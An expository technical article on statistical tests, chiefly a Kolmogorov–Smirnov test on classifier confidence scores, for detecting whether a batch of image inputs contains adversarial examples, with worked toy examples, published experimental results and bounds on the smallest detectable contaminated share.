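# Statistical tests on model confidence for detecting adversarial samples in a test batch

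## What a batch-level test asks

Batch-level adversarial detection uses a statistical test to decide whether a group of inputs to a trained classifier includes any that an attacker has altered. The defender judges the group as a whole rather than each input. To do this, the defender runs the classifier on every input in the group, records a summary of each output (usually the probability the model assigns to its top answer), and compares these values with the same kind of values from clean data. The comparison uses a two-sample test, which checks whether two sets of observations could come from the same distribution.

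Suppose an image classifier receives 1,000 unlabeled images in an hour. An attacker may have altered some of them, but the defender doesn't know whether any were altered, or how many. The defender also has older images from the same source and good reason to trust that they are clean. The new images are the suspect batch, of size m, and the older ones are the reference set, of size n.

### Adversarial examples and confidence

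An adversarial example is an input that someone has changed slightly to make a model misclassify it. Szegedy, Zaremba and colleagues (2013) first reported, in *Intriguing properties of neural networks*, that a barely visible change could make a neural network mislabel an image, and that the same change often fooled a second network trained on different data.

Such small changes may suffice because their effects add up across an image's many pixel values. *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples* (Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy, 2014) considers a classifier that scores an image by a weighted sum of these values. If every value moves by a tiny amount ε, up where its weight is positive and down where it is negative, the score rises by ε times the sum of the absolute weights. A colour image of 224 by 224 pixels has 150,528 values, so the score can rise by the sum of 150,528 small effects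 even though no value moves by more than ε. *Most Convolutional Networks Suffer from Small Adversarial Perturbations* (Daniely and Mehalel, 2026) proves a related result for convolutional networks with random weights. Under mild conditions, a successful perturbation exists whose length is of the order of the input's length divided by √d, where d is the number of input values. For the image above, √d is about 388.

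The perturbation budget, ε, defines how large a "slight" change can be. *Towards Evaluating the Robustness of Neural Networks* (Carlini and Wagner, 2016) describes several distances, and the one that fits this budget is L∞, the largest change to any one coordinate. On a pixel scale from 0 to 1, ε = 4/255 lets the attacker change any number of colour values, each by up to four of the 255 steps of an ordinary 8-bit image.

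Three attacks recur in the experiments on detection:

- The fast gradient sign method (FGSM), from Goodfellow and colleagues, computes how the model's loss changes with each input value and moves every value by ε in the direction that raises the loss, in one step.
- Projected gradient descent (PGD) takes many smaller steps of the same sort and after each one pulls the image back inside the budget. Mądry, Makelov and colleagues (2017), in *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks*, conjecture that attacks with access only to gradients will not do much better.
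- The Carlini–Wagner attack searches for the smallest change that moves the image into a class of the attacker's choosing.

A classifier produces one raw score per class. In the last step, the softmax function exponentiates each score and divides each result by their sum, which gives positive numbers that sum to 1. The largest of these numbers is the confidence. Scores of 5, 2 and 1, for example, become roughly 0.94, 0.05 and 0.02, so the confidence is 0.94.

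Setting aside every low-confidence image won't reliably catch adversarial examples, because a model can be as confident in a wrong answer as in a right one, or more so. When Goodfellow and colleagues ran FGSM with a large budget, ε = 0.25, against a handwritten-digit classifier, it misclassified 89.4% of the altered digits with an average confidence of 97.6%. An attack may still change the pattern of confidences over many inputs, and the change can go in either direction.

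### Why the defender cannot just measure accuracy

The obvious way to check a classifier under attack is to count its mistakes, but that requires labels. Researchers have tried to estimate the error rate without them. *Confidence and Dispersity as Signals* (2025), for example, tests how well a model's confidence, together with the spread of its predictions over the classes, tracks accuracy on unlabelled test sets.

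All such estimates rest on an assumption about what has changed. *Leveraging Unlabeled Data to Predict Out-of-Distribution Performance* (2022) proves that, for an arbitrary classifier, accuracy on new data is identifiable only if the labelled old data, the unlabelled new inputs and the assumptions about the shift together determine how the new inputs relate to their labels. *The Label Complexity of Useful Class-Conditional Prediction Sets under Distribution Shift* (2026) explains that collecting more unlabelled inputs does not help, because a larger sample gives a better estimate of the input distribution but no more information about how labels are assigned. *Counterfactual Model Testing Under Distribution Shift* (2026) describes the common solution, which is to assume that the relation between inputs and labels has stayed the same and to reweight the labelled reference data until they resemble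 the new batch.

An attacker can defeat this remedy without breaking the assumption, since a panda with a little added noise is still a panda. The attacker has chosen images that the classifier gets wrong even though it gets their unaltered neighbours right, so a reweighted reference set may reproduce the old, good accuracy. Serban, Poll and Visser (2018) remark in *Adversarial Examples* that some researchers treat adversarial examples as a case of covariate shift (a change in the inputs that should not change the right answers), and that the usual techniques against covariate shift do not help. Accuracy estimates based on confidence can fail just as badly. Taken at face value, the digit network's confidence implied an accuracy of nearly 98%, but its actual accuracy was about 11%.

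The defender can observe only the inputs and the model's outputs on them. Sun and Lampert (2018) note in *KS(conf)* that without labels, only a change in the distribution of the inputs is detectable. They replace each image by the model's confidence on it, because reliable tests on high-dimensional images are intractable. This replacement creates no extra false alarms, because a classifier is a fixed function, so if the new inputs follow the same distribution as the reference inputs, the confidences do too. But the test can miss a change in the inputs, since two different input distributions may yield the same distribution of confidences.

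### The mixture and the hypotheses

Write P for the distribution of clean inputs and A for the distribution of the adversarial examples that a given attacker produces. If each input in the suspect batch is adversarial with probability π, the batch comes from the mixture

Q = (1 − π)P + πA.

The number π is the contamination rate. At π = 0.05, a batch of 1,000 images contains about 50 adversarial ones, give or take about seven. In language model evaluation, "test-set contamination" usually refers to a different problem, in which test items have leaked into the training data.

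The expected average over a batch is the clean and adversarial averages weighted by their shares of the batch. Suppose that mean confidence is 0.94 on clean images and 0.74 on adversarial ones. If 5% of the batch is adversarial (π = 0.05), the expected mean is 0.93, only 0.01 below the clean mean, even though the two groups differ by 0.20. This dilution largely determines the smallest contamination rate that a test can detect.

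Since Q − P = π(A − P), the mixture differs from the clean distribution exactly when π is above zero and A differs from P. Grosse, Manoharan and colleagues (2017), in *On the (Statistical) Detection of Adversarial Examples*, argue that A must differ from P. In its simplest form, their argument is that the classifier gets most clean inputs right and all successful adversarial examples wrong, so the two cannot share a distribution. This seems correct for the inputs themselves, provided that an image determines its true label. But it does not carry over to confidence, because it does not rule out an attacker producing wrong answers with the same distribution of confidence as clean images.

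The null hypothesis of the test is that Q = P, and the alternative is that they differ. The defender picks a statistic, a number that grows as the suspect batch differs more from the reference set, and computes its p-value. This is the probability of getting a statistic at least this large if the null hypothesis is true. The defender flags the batch if the p-value is at or below a level α chosen in advance. Grosse and colleagues give 0.05 and 0.01 as typical choices of α.

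The level α is the false-alarm rate, the probability of flagging a clean batch. At α = 0.05, a defender who tests one clean batch an hour should expect about 1.2 false alarms a day. Power is the probability of flagging a contaminated batch. The defender can choose α but not power, which depends on the contamination rate, the attack, the sizes of the two samples and the statistic. A procedure that flags 5% of clean batches and 5% of contaminated ones has the intended false-alarm rate but is useless for detection. Because power can be this low, the absence of an alarm does not prove that a batch is clean.

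### A permutation test by hand

To compute a p-value, you need to know how the test statistic is distributed when the null hypothesis is true. Model confidences don't follow a convenient textbook distribution, so a permutation test finds the statistic's distribution by reshuffling the data.

For example, a reference set might hold five images with confidences 0.99, 0.97, 0.95, 0.92 and 0.88, and a suspect batch might hold three with confidences 0.93, 0.71 and 0.64. The reference mean is 0.942 and the batch mean is 0.760. If the test statistic is the absolute difference between the means, it equals 0.182. The Kolmogorov–Smirnov test instead uses the largest gap between the two cumulative distributions.

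Is that large? If the null hypothesis holds, all eight values come from one distribution, and any three of them could equally well have ended up as the suspect batch. So pool the eight, pick out three in every possible way, and recompute the difference each time. There are 56 ways. These four give the largest differences:

| Three values treated as the batch | Difference in means |
|---|---|
| 0.64, 0.71, 0.88 | 0.209 |
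| 0.64, 0.71, 0.92 | 0.187 |
| 0.64, 0.71, 0.93 (the actual batch) | 0.182 |
| 0.64, 0.71, 0.95 | 0.171 |

Three of the 56 splits reach 0.182 or more, so the p-value is 3/56, about 0.054. At α = 0.05 the test narrowly fails to flag the batch, even though two of its three images have confidences far below any in the reference set. The third, ordinary-looking image is enough to prevent detection. If its confidence were 0.80 instead of 0.93, the actual split would be the most extreme of all, the p-value would drop to 1/56, about 0.018, and the test would flag the batch. With three batch images and five reference images, the p-value can never be lower than 1/56, so at α = 0.01 the test would have no power against any attack.

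The limit on false alarms is guaranteed because, under the null hypothesis, each of the 56 splits is equally likely to be the one that occurred. The chance that it is one of the two most extreme is therefore 2/56, or 3.6%, which is within the 5% allowance. This reasoning holds for any shape of confidence distribution, but it requires the inputs to be interchangeable. Serban and colleagues describe the standard assumption in machine learning that examples are independent draws from one distribution, and a thousand consecutive frames from a single camera do not meet it.

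With 1,000 images on each side there are about 10^600 possible splits, so in practice tests use a random sample of them. *USAD* (Zhou, Tian and colleagues, 2026), which tests features from inside the network rather than confidences, pools the two sets, splits the pool at random many times, and recomputes the statistic each time. It flags the batch if the actual statistic exceeds the 1 − α quantile of the recomputed ones.

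### Contaminated, how badly, and by which inputs

Someone who runs the classifier will want to know whether the batch is contaminated, at what rate, and which images are responsible. A two-sample test checks only whether Q equals P, which is relevant to the first question but doesn't fully answer it. Zhou and colleagues state explicitly that rejection establishes a difference in distribution, not an attack, so natural drift, such as a change of season or camera, can also cause rejection.

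The contamination rate π is hard to estimate. A small p-value does not mean a high rate, since a very large batch can produce one even when only a tiny share is adversarial. Even knowing the confidence distribution Q exactly does not determine the rate. Suppose a tenth of the source is adversarial, with confidences distributed as A. Q is the same if a fifth of the source is adversarial, with half of those images' confidences distributed as A and half distributed like clean ones, because 0.8P + 0.2(½P + ½A) = 0.9P + 0.1A. No amount of confidence data can separate the two cases. Unless the defender knows something about A, the data can give at most a lower limit on π.

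The test does not identify the responsible images. Grosse and colleagues compare it to an intrusion detection system, which reveals that somebody has got in without identifying the particular intrusion. In the toy batch, the image at 0.71 may be a clean but blurry photograph, and the one at 0.93 may be adversarial. Sun and Lampert point out that certainty about single images is possible only where clean and unexpected data never overlap. They instead offer the operator a filter that rescales confidences so that clean images would fall evenly into equal bins, finds the fullest bin, and returns a few images from it. If clean data would put about 40 images in each bin and the fullest holds 80, roughly half of the images in that bin are probably unexpected. This rough estimate is likely somewhat high because the filter picked the bin for being full, and it applies only to that bin, so it is not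 an estimate of π.

Zhou and colleagues also split their statistic into a contribution from each input to rank the batch from most to least suspicious. They claim no error guarantee for the ranking, and leave the identification of single inputs to separate per-input detectors. Those detectors face a harder problem. According to work by Florian Tramèr that Zhou and colleagues cite, detecting individual adversarial examples is nearly as hard as classifying them correctly.

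## The Kolmogorov–Smirnov test on confidence scores

A permutation test has to reshuffle the data for every batch. Sun and Lampert avoid this with KS(conf), short for Kolmogorov–Smirnov test of confidences, which they published in full in 2019. It compares the whole distribution of confidence scores rather than the mean, and a short formula gives the threshold. The defender needs only these scores, so the method works on a purchased classifier whose internals are hidden. The defender also doesn't have to guess how the inputs might change.

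### Calibration and testing

Calibration happens once, while somebody can still vouch for the inputs. The defender runs the classifier on the n reference images and sorts their confidences as Z₁, …, Zₙ. The aim is to estimate F, the cumulative distribution function, which gives the share of clean images with confidence at or below any given value. The k-th smallest score gets the value k/(n + 1), and straight lines join these points, starting from F(0) = 0 and ending at F(1) = 1. For a score z between Zₖ and Zₖ₊₁, this means

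F(z) = k/(n + 1) + (z − Zₖ) / ((n + 1)(Zₖ₊₁ − Zₖ)).

Confidence scores cluster near 1, so a histogram, the main alternative to interpolation, would leave most equal-width bins almost empty. Interpolation requires distinct scores, and adding a little random noise breaks any ties.

To test a batch, the defender replaces each new score Z by F(Z), which is roughly its percentile among clean scores. In a clean batch these percentiles should spread evenly between 0 and 1. Sort them as U₁ ≤ … ≤ Uₘ. Their own cumulative distribution is a staircase that jumps from (k − 1)/m to k/m at Uₖ, while the cumulative distribution of perfectly even values is a diagonal line. The test statistic is the largest vertical gap between the two, and it must occur at one end of a jump:

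D = the largest, over all k, of Uₖ − (k − 1)/m and k/m − Uₖ.

The test flags the batch if D exceeds a threshold θ.

The toy data from the permutation test has reference confidences 0.88, 0.92, 0.95, 0.97 and 0.99 and batch confidences 0.64, 0.71 and 0.93. The score 0.93 lies a third of the way from the second reference score to the third, so F(0.93) = 2/6 + (1/3)(1/6) = 0.389. The other two batch scores lie below every reference score, where F rises linearly from 0 to 1/6.

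| Batch score | F(Z) | Gap at the foot of the jump | Gap at the top of the jump |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.64 | 0.121 | 0.121 | 0.212 |
| 0.71 | 0.134 | −0.199 | 0.532 |
| 0.93 | 0.389 | −0.278 | 0.611 |

The Kolmogorov–Smirnov statistic is D = 0.611, below the exact threshold of 0.708 for three images at α = 0.05, so the test does not flag the batch. The permutation test on means did not flag it either.

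Changing 0.93 to 0.80, as before, raises D to 0.848, which exceeds even the 1% threshold of 0.829. This is suspicious, because a permutation test on the same eight numbers can't produce a p-value below 1/56, or 1.8%. KS(conf) treats F as known exactly, but five reference scores determine it very poorly. If all eight images are clean, there is a 1 in 56 chance that the three batch scores all fall below the five reference scores, and an equal chance that they all fall above. Either way, D is at least 5/6, or 0.833. A test with a nominal false-alarm rate of 1% would therefore flag at least 3.6% of clean batches. Sun and Lampert intend their threshold for reference sets much larger than the batch, and use 50,000 reference images themselves.

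### One threshold for every classifier

The threshold is approximately

θ = √( ln(2/α) / (2m) ).

The formula comes from the Dvoretzky–Kiefer–Wolfowitz–Massart inequality, which *Statistical Model Checking Beyond Means* (2025) gives in an equivalent form. For m independent draws, the probability that the empirical cumulative distribution differs from the true one by more than θ anywhere is at most 2exp(−2mθ²). Setting this bound equal to α and solving for θ gives θ = √(ln(2/α)/(2m)). For m = 1,000, this is 0.0429 at α = 0.05 and 0.0515 at α = 0.01, compared with exact values of 0.0428 and 0.0513 in Sun and Lampert's table. The approximation is less accurate for tiny batches (0.784 against 0.708 for three images at α = 0.05), but the error raises the threshold, so it produces fewer alarms.

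The formula doesn't depend on the classifier because, if F is continuous and the batch is clean, the probability that F(Z) ≤ u equals the probability that Z ≤ F⁻¹(u), which is u. The transformed scores are therefore uniform whatever the shape of the original distribution, so D always behaves like the same function of m uniform random numbers. *Using Kolmogorov-Smirnov Distance for Measuring Distribution Shift in Machine Learning* (2025) cites the large-sample result that D times the square root of the sample size converges to the Kolmogorov distribution for every reference distribution. The defender can therefore change α without going back to the reference data, whereas a test on mean confidence has no universal table and needs new simulations for each new α.

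The same reasoning covers recalibration, which adjusts a classifier's scores to better match its actual accuracy. If the defender passes every confidence score, clean and suspect, through the same strictly increasing function, the scores keep their order. The share of clean scores below a given image's score therefore stays the same, and so does D. This means that a classifier's overconfidence does not by itself weaken the test.

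Sun and Lampert describe the test as invariant to calibration techniques in general, which is slightly too strong. Temperature scaling, a common technique, divides all the raw class scores by a constant before the softmax, and its effect on the top probability depends on the other classes. For example, if one image has class probabilities of 0.69, 0.31 and almost 0, and another has 0.80, 0.10 and 0.10, a temperature of 2 lowers their confidences to about 0.60 and 0.59, reversing their order. The false-alarm rate is still controlled if the defender recomputes F after the rescaling, but the test result for a particular batch can change.

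### Why single scores fail

The simplest alternative to a batch test is to flag each individual image whose confidence falls below a cut-off. Sun and Lampert tested this on five image classifiers trained on ImageNet, a collection of photographs in 1,000 classes. Their unexpected images were 7,913 photographs from Animals with Attributes 2 (AwA2), showing ten kinds of animal that are not among the ImageNet classes, and 3,456 video frames from DAVIS, some with motion blur.

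Sun and Lampert summarise the detector by its AUC, the area under the curve of true alarms against false alarms. Here it equals the probability that a random clean image has higher confidence than a random unexpected one, so 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. They found AUCs of 0.54 to 0.64 on AwA2 and 0.69 to 0.75 on DAVIS.

A cleverer rule for reading the same scores could not have rescued the detector. Any rule for single scores amounts to a set S of values that trigger an alarm. Its true-positive rate is the probability that an unexpected image's score lands in S, and its false-positive rate is the same probability for a clean image. The total-variation distance between two distributions is the largest difference in probability they give to any set at all. So the true-positive rate can't exceed the false-positive rate by more than the total-variation distance, TV, however ingenious the choice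 of S. For cut-off rules there is also a ceiling on the AUC:

AUC ≤ ½(1 + 2TV − TV²).

The estimated distances were 0.09 to 0.19 on AwA2 and 0.28 to 0.37 on DAVIS. ResNet50 had the largest distance on AwA2, which limits the detection rate to at most 20% at a false-alarm rate of 1%.

The bound applies to a fixed set of scores, so changing how the classifier produces them might help. ODIN, an earlier method, slightly alters each image to raise the classifier's confidence and rescales the softmax. Even with settings chosen to maximize its performance on the test data, its AUC reached only 0.54 to 0.71 on AwA2 and 0.69 to 0.80 on DAVIS. ODIN also requires access to the network's internals.

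The bound does not apply to a batch because a batch provides many scores. Random variation in the empirical distribution of m scores shrinks in proportion to 1/√m, while the shift in the distribution stays the same size. A larger batch can therefore raise the detection rate at a fixed false-alarm rate, whereas a single-score detector can detect more only by accepting more false alarms.

### The batch experiments

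Sun and Lampert calibrated on the 50,000 ImageNet validation images and drew clean batches from the 100,000 test images. The networks were MobileNet25, SqueezeNet, ResNet50, VGG19 and NASNetAlarge, ranging from 0.48 million to 144 million parameters. KS(conf) had several rivals:

- The mean test flags a batch whose average confidence is too low. Its threshold comes from drawing many batches from the validation set and finding a value that at most a share α of them fall below.
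- The z-test also uses the average, but takes its threshold from a normal distribution.
- The log-mean test averages the logarithms of the confidences, which amounts to multiplying the confidences together.
- Symmetric versions of these tests also flag averages that are too high, and allow α/2 for false alarms on each side.
- The chi-squared test ignores confidence and compares how often the classifier predicts each class.

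Sun and Lampert first measured how often each test raised an alarm on clean data over 10,000 batches, for four batch sizes from 1 to 1,000 and eight values of α. KS(conf) and the mean test raised alarms at close to the chosen rate. The z-test raised too many, especially in small batches, where the average is far from normally distributed. The chi-squared test raised far too many. A rule of thumb for that test requires at least five expected images per class, which for 1,000 classes means a batch of at least 5,000. Sun and Lampert dropped the z-test and the chi-squared test.

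They then fed the remaining tests batches made up entirely of unexpected images, 1,000 at a time, with α = 0.01. Every test caught every DAVIS batch, and every batch of bats, giraffes, horses, rats or walruses. The remaining cases separate the tests. Each figure is the share of batches flagged, averaged over the five networks:

| Content of the batch | KS(conf) | Mean | Log-mean | Symmetric mean | Symmetric log-mean |
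|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| All ten AwA2 classes | 1.00 | 0.99 | 0.85 | 0.97 | 0.80 |
| Blue whale | 1.00 | 0.00 | 0.00 | 0.43 | 0.00 |
| Bobcat | 1.00 | 0.00 | 0.00 | 1.00 | 0.00 |
| Dolphin | 1.00 | 1.00 | 0.60 | 1.00 | 0.60 |
| Seal | 1.00 | 0.00 | 0.00 | 1.00 | 0.00 |
| Sheep | 1.00 | 0.00 | 0.00 | 0.80 | 0.00 |
| Copies of one ImageNet image | 1.00 | 0.40 | 0.34 | 0.96 | 0.96 |
| Copies of one AwA2 image | 1.00 | 0.51 | 0.44 | 0.96 | 0.44 |
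| Copies of one DAVIS frame | 1.00 | 0.71 | 0.65 | 0.97 | 0.65 |

A one-sided mean test can miss unfamiliar inputs that raise the average confidence, as happened with the bobcat images. None of the networks had a bobcat class, yet they were more confident on bobcats than on ordinary ImageNet images. This moved the average away from the lower threshold, so the test flagged bobcat batches even less often than the 1% it allows for clean batches. The test could miss attacks for the same reason, since adversarial examples can also have very high confidence, as the handwritten-digit experiment showed.

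Adding an upper threshold fixes the mean test's failures on bobcats and seals, but not on blue whales. The symmetric mean test failed completely on blue whales with VGG19, while with NASNetAlarge it did at least as well as KS(conf). The mean can stay the same while the distribution changes shape, and whether this happens depends on both the network and the images.

This breadth makes KS(conf) slightly less sensitive to some shifts. On the mixture of all AwA2 classes, with SqueezeNet, the mean test usually did slightly better at smaller batch sizes, and on several easy shifts KS(conf) needed somewhat larger batches than the other tests. A test designed to detect only a drop in confidence has the advantage when confidence simply drops. For single AwA2 classes, KS(conf) became reliable at batch sizes between 50 and 1,000, depending on the class and network.

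The perfect scores for single classes may be slightly inflated. The ten classes average 791 images each, so at least some of the batches of 1,000 must have contained repeats. Repeated images make a batch less like independent draws and can increase D by themselves.

### A batch of identical images

The last three rows of the table simulate a frozen camera, which sends the same picture over and over. When that picture is an ordinary ImageNet photograph, a single-image detector does no better than chance (its AUC is exactly 0.5), because each copy looks like a normal draw from the clean distribution.

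KS(conf) detects the batch because its scores are identical. If every transformed score equals u, the empirical distribution function jumps from 0 to 1 at u. The gap is u just before the jump and 1 − u just after it, so D, the larger of the two, is at least 0.5. The exact 1% threshold is 0.489 for ten images and 0.290 for thirty, so ten copies of any image are therefore enough to trigger an alarm. Sun and Lampert report reliable detection from batches of about 30.

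The mean test does worse because the average confidence of 1,000 copies is the confidence of the one image. The test flags a batch only if this value falls outside the range it accepts for averages of 1,000 different images. That range is narrow, so the symmetric test catches 96% of the repeated ImageNet images and misses only those close to the clean average. The one-sided version also misses nearly every image above the average, so it catches only 40%.

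### Mixed batches

So far every image in the suspect batch was unexpected. Sun and Lampert also simulated diluted batches, again with natural images, by taking a share β of each batch from an AwA2 class and the rest from the ImageNet test set. Their β corresponds to the contamination rate π. They again used 1,000 images and α = 0.01.

Dilution shrinks the largest gap between the cumulative distributions in proportion to β, just as it shrinks a difference in means, but θ stays at 0.051. The next section gives the share that remains detectable.

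The results resembled those for the undiluted batches. Every test detected bats on every network once their share passed a critical level. Some tests detected bobcats reliably, while others failed to do so at any share. For blue whales, some tests worked only at high shares. The critical share also depended on the network, and ResNet50 allowed perfect detection at lower shares than MobileNet25. A defender therefore can't assume that a detection limit measured on one classifier applies to another, even when the unexpected images are the same.

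In their 2018 preprint, Sun and Lampert also used these mixtures to test the filter that picks out suspicious images after an alarm. They had it return ten images and counted how many were unexpected. The filter consistently beat a random choice. The intuitive alternative, picking the ten images with the lowest confidence, sometimes worked very well, as with bats, but did worse than random on blue whales and bobcats.

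### What the experiments leave open

These images were photographs of unfamiliar animals, video frames and repeated pictures, and further experiments simulated camera faults such as blur and dead pixels. None of the images was an adversarial example, so the results show that KS(conf) detects several natural changes in the confidence distribution, but not how much an attack changes it. The size of a perturbation is a poor guide to that change. KS(conf) failed to detect random pixel noise with a standard deviation of 5 on the 255-step scale on any of the five networks, even in batches of 10,000, but a deliberately chosen perturbation of that size would affect a classifier far more.

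The networks are also old. The best, NASNetAlarge, had a top-1 error of 17.5% on ImageNet, and the worst, MobileNet25, had 48.4%. Confidence distributions varied widely even among these five, so the batch sizes and detection rates may not hold for current models. The mathematics of the threshold doesn't depend on the network, though, and the test is still used. *Online Shift Detection and Conformal Adaptation for Deployed Safety Classifiers* (2026) uses it to compare a sliding window of recent scores with a frozen reference distribution, as a well-understood monitor that takes little compute. *Distribution Shift Detection in Remote Sensing Imagery using Machine Learning Models* (2026) evaluates the versions in two monitoring libraries, Alibi-Detect and NannyML.

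Sun and Lampert list several shortcomings of their method, including its need for a batch of images. KS(conf) can be applied to a single image, but the test is then weak. At α = 0.05, it flags an image if its confidence falls in the top or bottom 2.5% of the clean scores. Because confidence falls more often than it rises on unexpected data, they suggest that an asymmetric version might work with smaller batches.

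As the batch grows, the KS test will eventually detect any difference between two distributions, including differences too small for an operator to care about and those caused by errors in the estimate of F. The reference set must therefore grow with the batch. If both are large and equal in size, the threshold meant for a 5% false-alarm rate flags about 31% of clean batches. Sun and Lampert suggest limiting the batch size or switching to the two-sample form of the test, which allows for sampling error in both the batch and the reference set. For large samples, the two-sample form multiplies θ by √(1 + m/n), which raises it by 1% for a batch of 1,000 images and a reference set of 50,000, and by 41% when the two are equal in size.

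Successive video frames are a problem for this test, as they are for the permutation test. Sun and Lampert expect that handling them would require a more elaborate, empirical calibration. The DAVIS experiment doesn't show whether this is so, because it used random batches of frames rather than successive ones.

Sun and Lampert warn that KS(conf) might fail against an adversary who can alter every image in the batch with a procedure fitted to that image and that classifier. This is the test's most serious shortcoming for detecting adversarial samples. Sun and Lampert add that any test based on confidence has the same weakness, since such an adversary can tune the changes to keep the confidence scores the same.

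## How small a contaminated share can be detected

A defender can estimate in advance the kind of critical share that Sun and Lampert observed in their diluted batches. This minimum detectable contamination rate is the smallest contaminated share, π, at which a test reaches a chosen power for a given batch size, false-alarm rate and attack.

When a share π of the batch is adversarial, the difference between the mixture Q and the clean distribution P is π times the difference between the adversarial distribution A and P. If mean confidence is δ lower under A than under P, it is πδ lower under Q than under P. Similarly, if the largest gap between the cumulative distributions of A and P is Δ, the largest gap between those of Q and P is πΔ.

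In an invented example, a classifier's confidence on clean images has a mean of 0.92 and a standard deviation σ of 0.12. On the images from one attack, the mean is 0.77, so δ = 0.15, and the largest gap Δ is 0.4. The defender accepts a false-alarm rate of 0.05 and wants a power of 0.8.

### The mean test

The average of m clean confidences has a standard deviation of σ/√m and, for large m, a roughly normal distribution. A one-sided mean test flags the batch if its average is more than z_{1−α}σ/√m below the clean mean, where z_p is the value that a standard normal variable stays below with probability p.

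Contamination moves the centre of the batch average down by πδ. Let β be the probability of missing a contaminated batch, so that the power is 1 − β. To reach this power, the centre must lie a further z_{1−β}σ/√m below the threshold. Adding the two distances and solving for π gives

π ≈ (z_{1−α} + z_{1−β})σ / (δ√m).

Shihab, Akter and Sharma (2026), in *When Is Benchmark Contamination Detectable?*, derive the same formula for finding what share of a benchmark's questions a language model saw in training. They call δ/σ the efficacy of a score. In the example, the efficacy is 1.25 and the two z-values are 1.645 and 0.842, so π ≈ 1.99/√m. The smallest share the test can detect is about 20% with 100 images, 6.3% with 1,000 and 2% with 10,000.

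Halving the smallest detectable share takes four times as many images. Detecting a 1% share would take about 40,000 images, and detecting 0.1% about 4 million. The number of adversarial images that can go unnoticed grows with the batch, from about 20 in 100 to about 200 in 10,000, even though their share falls.

A larger batch helps only if the contamination lasts. Suppose 1,000 images arrive in an hour, including a single burst of 40 adversarial ones. The burst makes up 4% of the hour's images, which is below the 6.3% detection limit. If the defender instead tests ten batches of 100 and the burst falls within one of them, it makes up 40% of that batch. Running ten tests requires a stricter α of 0.005 in each, which raises the detection limit for 100 images from 20% to about 27%, still below 40%.

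The formula assumes that contamination leaves the spread of the scores unchanged. In fact the variance of the mixture is

σ_Q² = (1 − π)σ² + πσ_A² + π(1 − π)δ²,

where σ_A is the standard deviation of the adversarial confidences. The last term arises because the two groups have different means. The threshold still depends on σ, since the defender sets it for clean batches, but the batch average now varies with σ_Q. The corrected condition is πδ√m = z_{1−α}σ + z_{1−β}σ_Q, which has π on both sides and takes a few rounds of substitution to solve. If σ_A is 0.2, the detectable rate rises from 20% to 22% for 100 images and from 6.3% to 6.5% for 1,000, and stays at 2% for 10,000.

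The normal approximation is a bigger problem in small batches. Shihab and colleagues continued training language models on half of a text collection, then used the formula to calculate how many items they would need to detect the training data with 80% power. The formula gave small sample sizes, from 8 to 42 items in one set of trials. In a later set, the actual power at the calculated size was below 80% in all nine setups that passed their validity checks, ranging from 1% to 74%.

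They had more success with simulation. They repeatedly drew from recorded scores of seen and unseen items, ran the actual test on each draw, and increased the sample size until the power was high enough. In eight of the nine setups this gave a power of 0.785 to 0.92, and in the ninth the procedure returned no recommended size. A defender can do the same by mixing recorded confidence scores from clean and adversarial samples at known rates and counting how often the test raises an alarm.

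### The Kolmogorov–Smirnov test

The KS test flags a batch when its statistic D exceeds the threshold θ from the previous section. Consider the confidence value at which the clean and adversarial cumulative distributions differ most. The expected gap there between the batch and the clean data is πΔ. The share of the batch at or below that value is an average of m zeros and ones, and Hoeffding's inequality limits how far such an average strays. The probability that it misses its expected value by more than s in a given direction is at most exp(−2ms²). Setting this equal to β and solving for s shows that the test has a power of at least 1 − β if

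πΔ ≥ θ + √( ln(1/β) / (2m) ).

In the example, θ is about 1.36/√m and the second term is about 0.90/√m. Dividing their sum by Δ = 0.4 gives π ≥ 5.64/√m, which is 56% for 100 images, 18% for 1,000 and 5.6% for 10,000.

Hoeffding's inequality guarantees 80% power at these rates, but the test may well reach that power at lower ones. Using a normal approximation instead lowers the 18% to about 14%. The true figure is lower still, because D is the largest gap at any confidence value and the calculation uses the gap at only one. The 18% and 6.3% figures therefore don't show that the mean test is three times as sensitive. The mean test also gains some power because it tests only for a fall in confidence.

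The same bound helps explain the results on diluted natural images. With 1,000 images and α = 0.01, its right-hand side is 0.080. Sun and Lampert estimated the total-variation distance between confidences on the AwA2 animals and on ImageNet as 0.19 for ResNet50 and 0.10 for MobileNet25. Δ cannot exceed these distances, so the guarantee applies only to shares of at least 42% for ResNet50 and about 80% for MobileNet25, even though the test detected every undiluted batch.

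### The reference set limits the gain from larger batches

Both calculations treat the clean distribution as known. In practice the defender estimates the clean mean from n reference images, and this estimate has variance σ²/n. The difference between the batch and reference averages then has variance σ²(1/m + 1/n), so 1/m in the mean-test formula becomes 1/m + 1/n.

| Batch size | Mean test, clean mean known | Mean test, 1,000 reference images | KS bound, clean distribution known |
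|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 20% | 21% | 56% |
| 1,000 | 6.3% | 8.9% | 18% |
| 10,000 | 2.0% | 6.6% | 5.6% |

With 1,000 reference images, the smallest detectable contaminated share cannot fall below 6.3%, however large the batch. Detecting a 1% share with equal numbers of suspect and reference images would take about 79,000 of each.

### A limit on every test

Whether a better statistic could find a much smaller share in the same scores depends on how often adversarial images produce each confidence value compared with clean ones. Let r be the ratio of the adversarial density A to the clean density P at a given confidence. The χ² divergence χ²(A‖P) is the average of (r − 1)² over clean data. It is zero if the two distributions are equal, and large if adversarial images often produce scores that are rare among clean ones.

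The density ratio of the mixture to the clean distribution is 1 + π(r − 1). Subtracting 1, squaring and averaging gives

χ²(Q‖P) = π²χ²(A‖P).

A contamination rate of 1% thus leaves only one ten-thousandth of the divergence. For a batch of m independent scores the ratios multiply, and the divergence of the whole batch is (1 + π²χ²)^m − 1, where χ is the square root of χ²(A‖P). Half the square root of this divergence is an upper limit on the total-variation distance between contaminated and clean batches. As with single scores, that distance limits how far the detection rate of any test can exceed its false-alarm rate. Shihab and colleagues therefore obtain, for every test,

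power ≤ α + ½√( (1 + π²χ²)^m − 1 ).

If π is far below 1/(χ√m), the second term is close to zero and the test does little better than flagging batches at random. The smallest detectable rate is therefore of order 1/(χ√m), and a better statistic can improve only the constant. The same limit applies if the attacker plants exactly k adversarial images and the defender doesn't know which they are, so the smallest detectable k is of order √m/χ.

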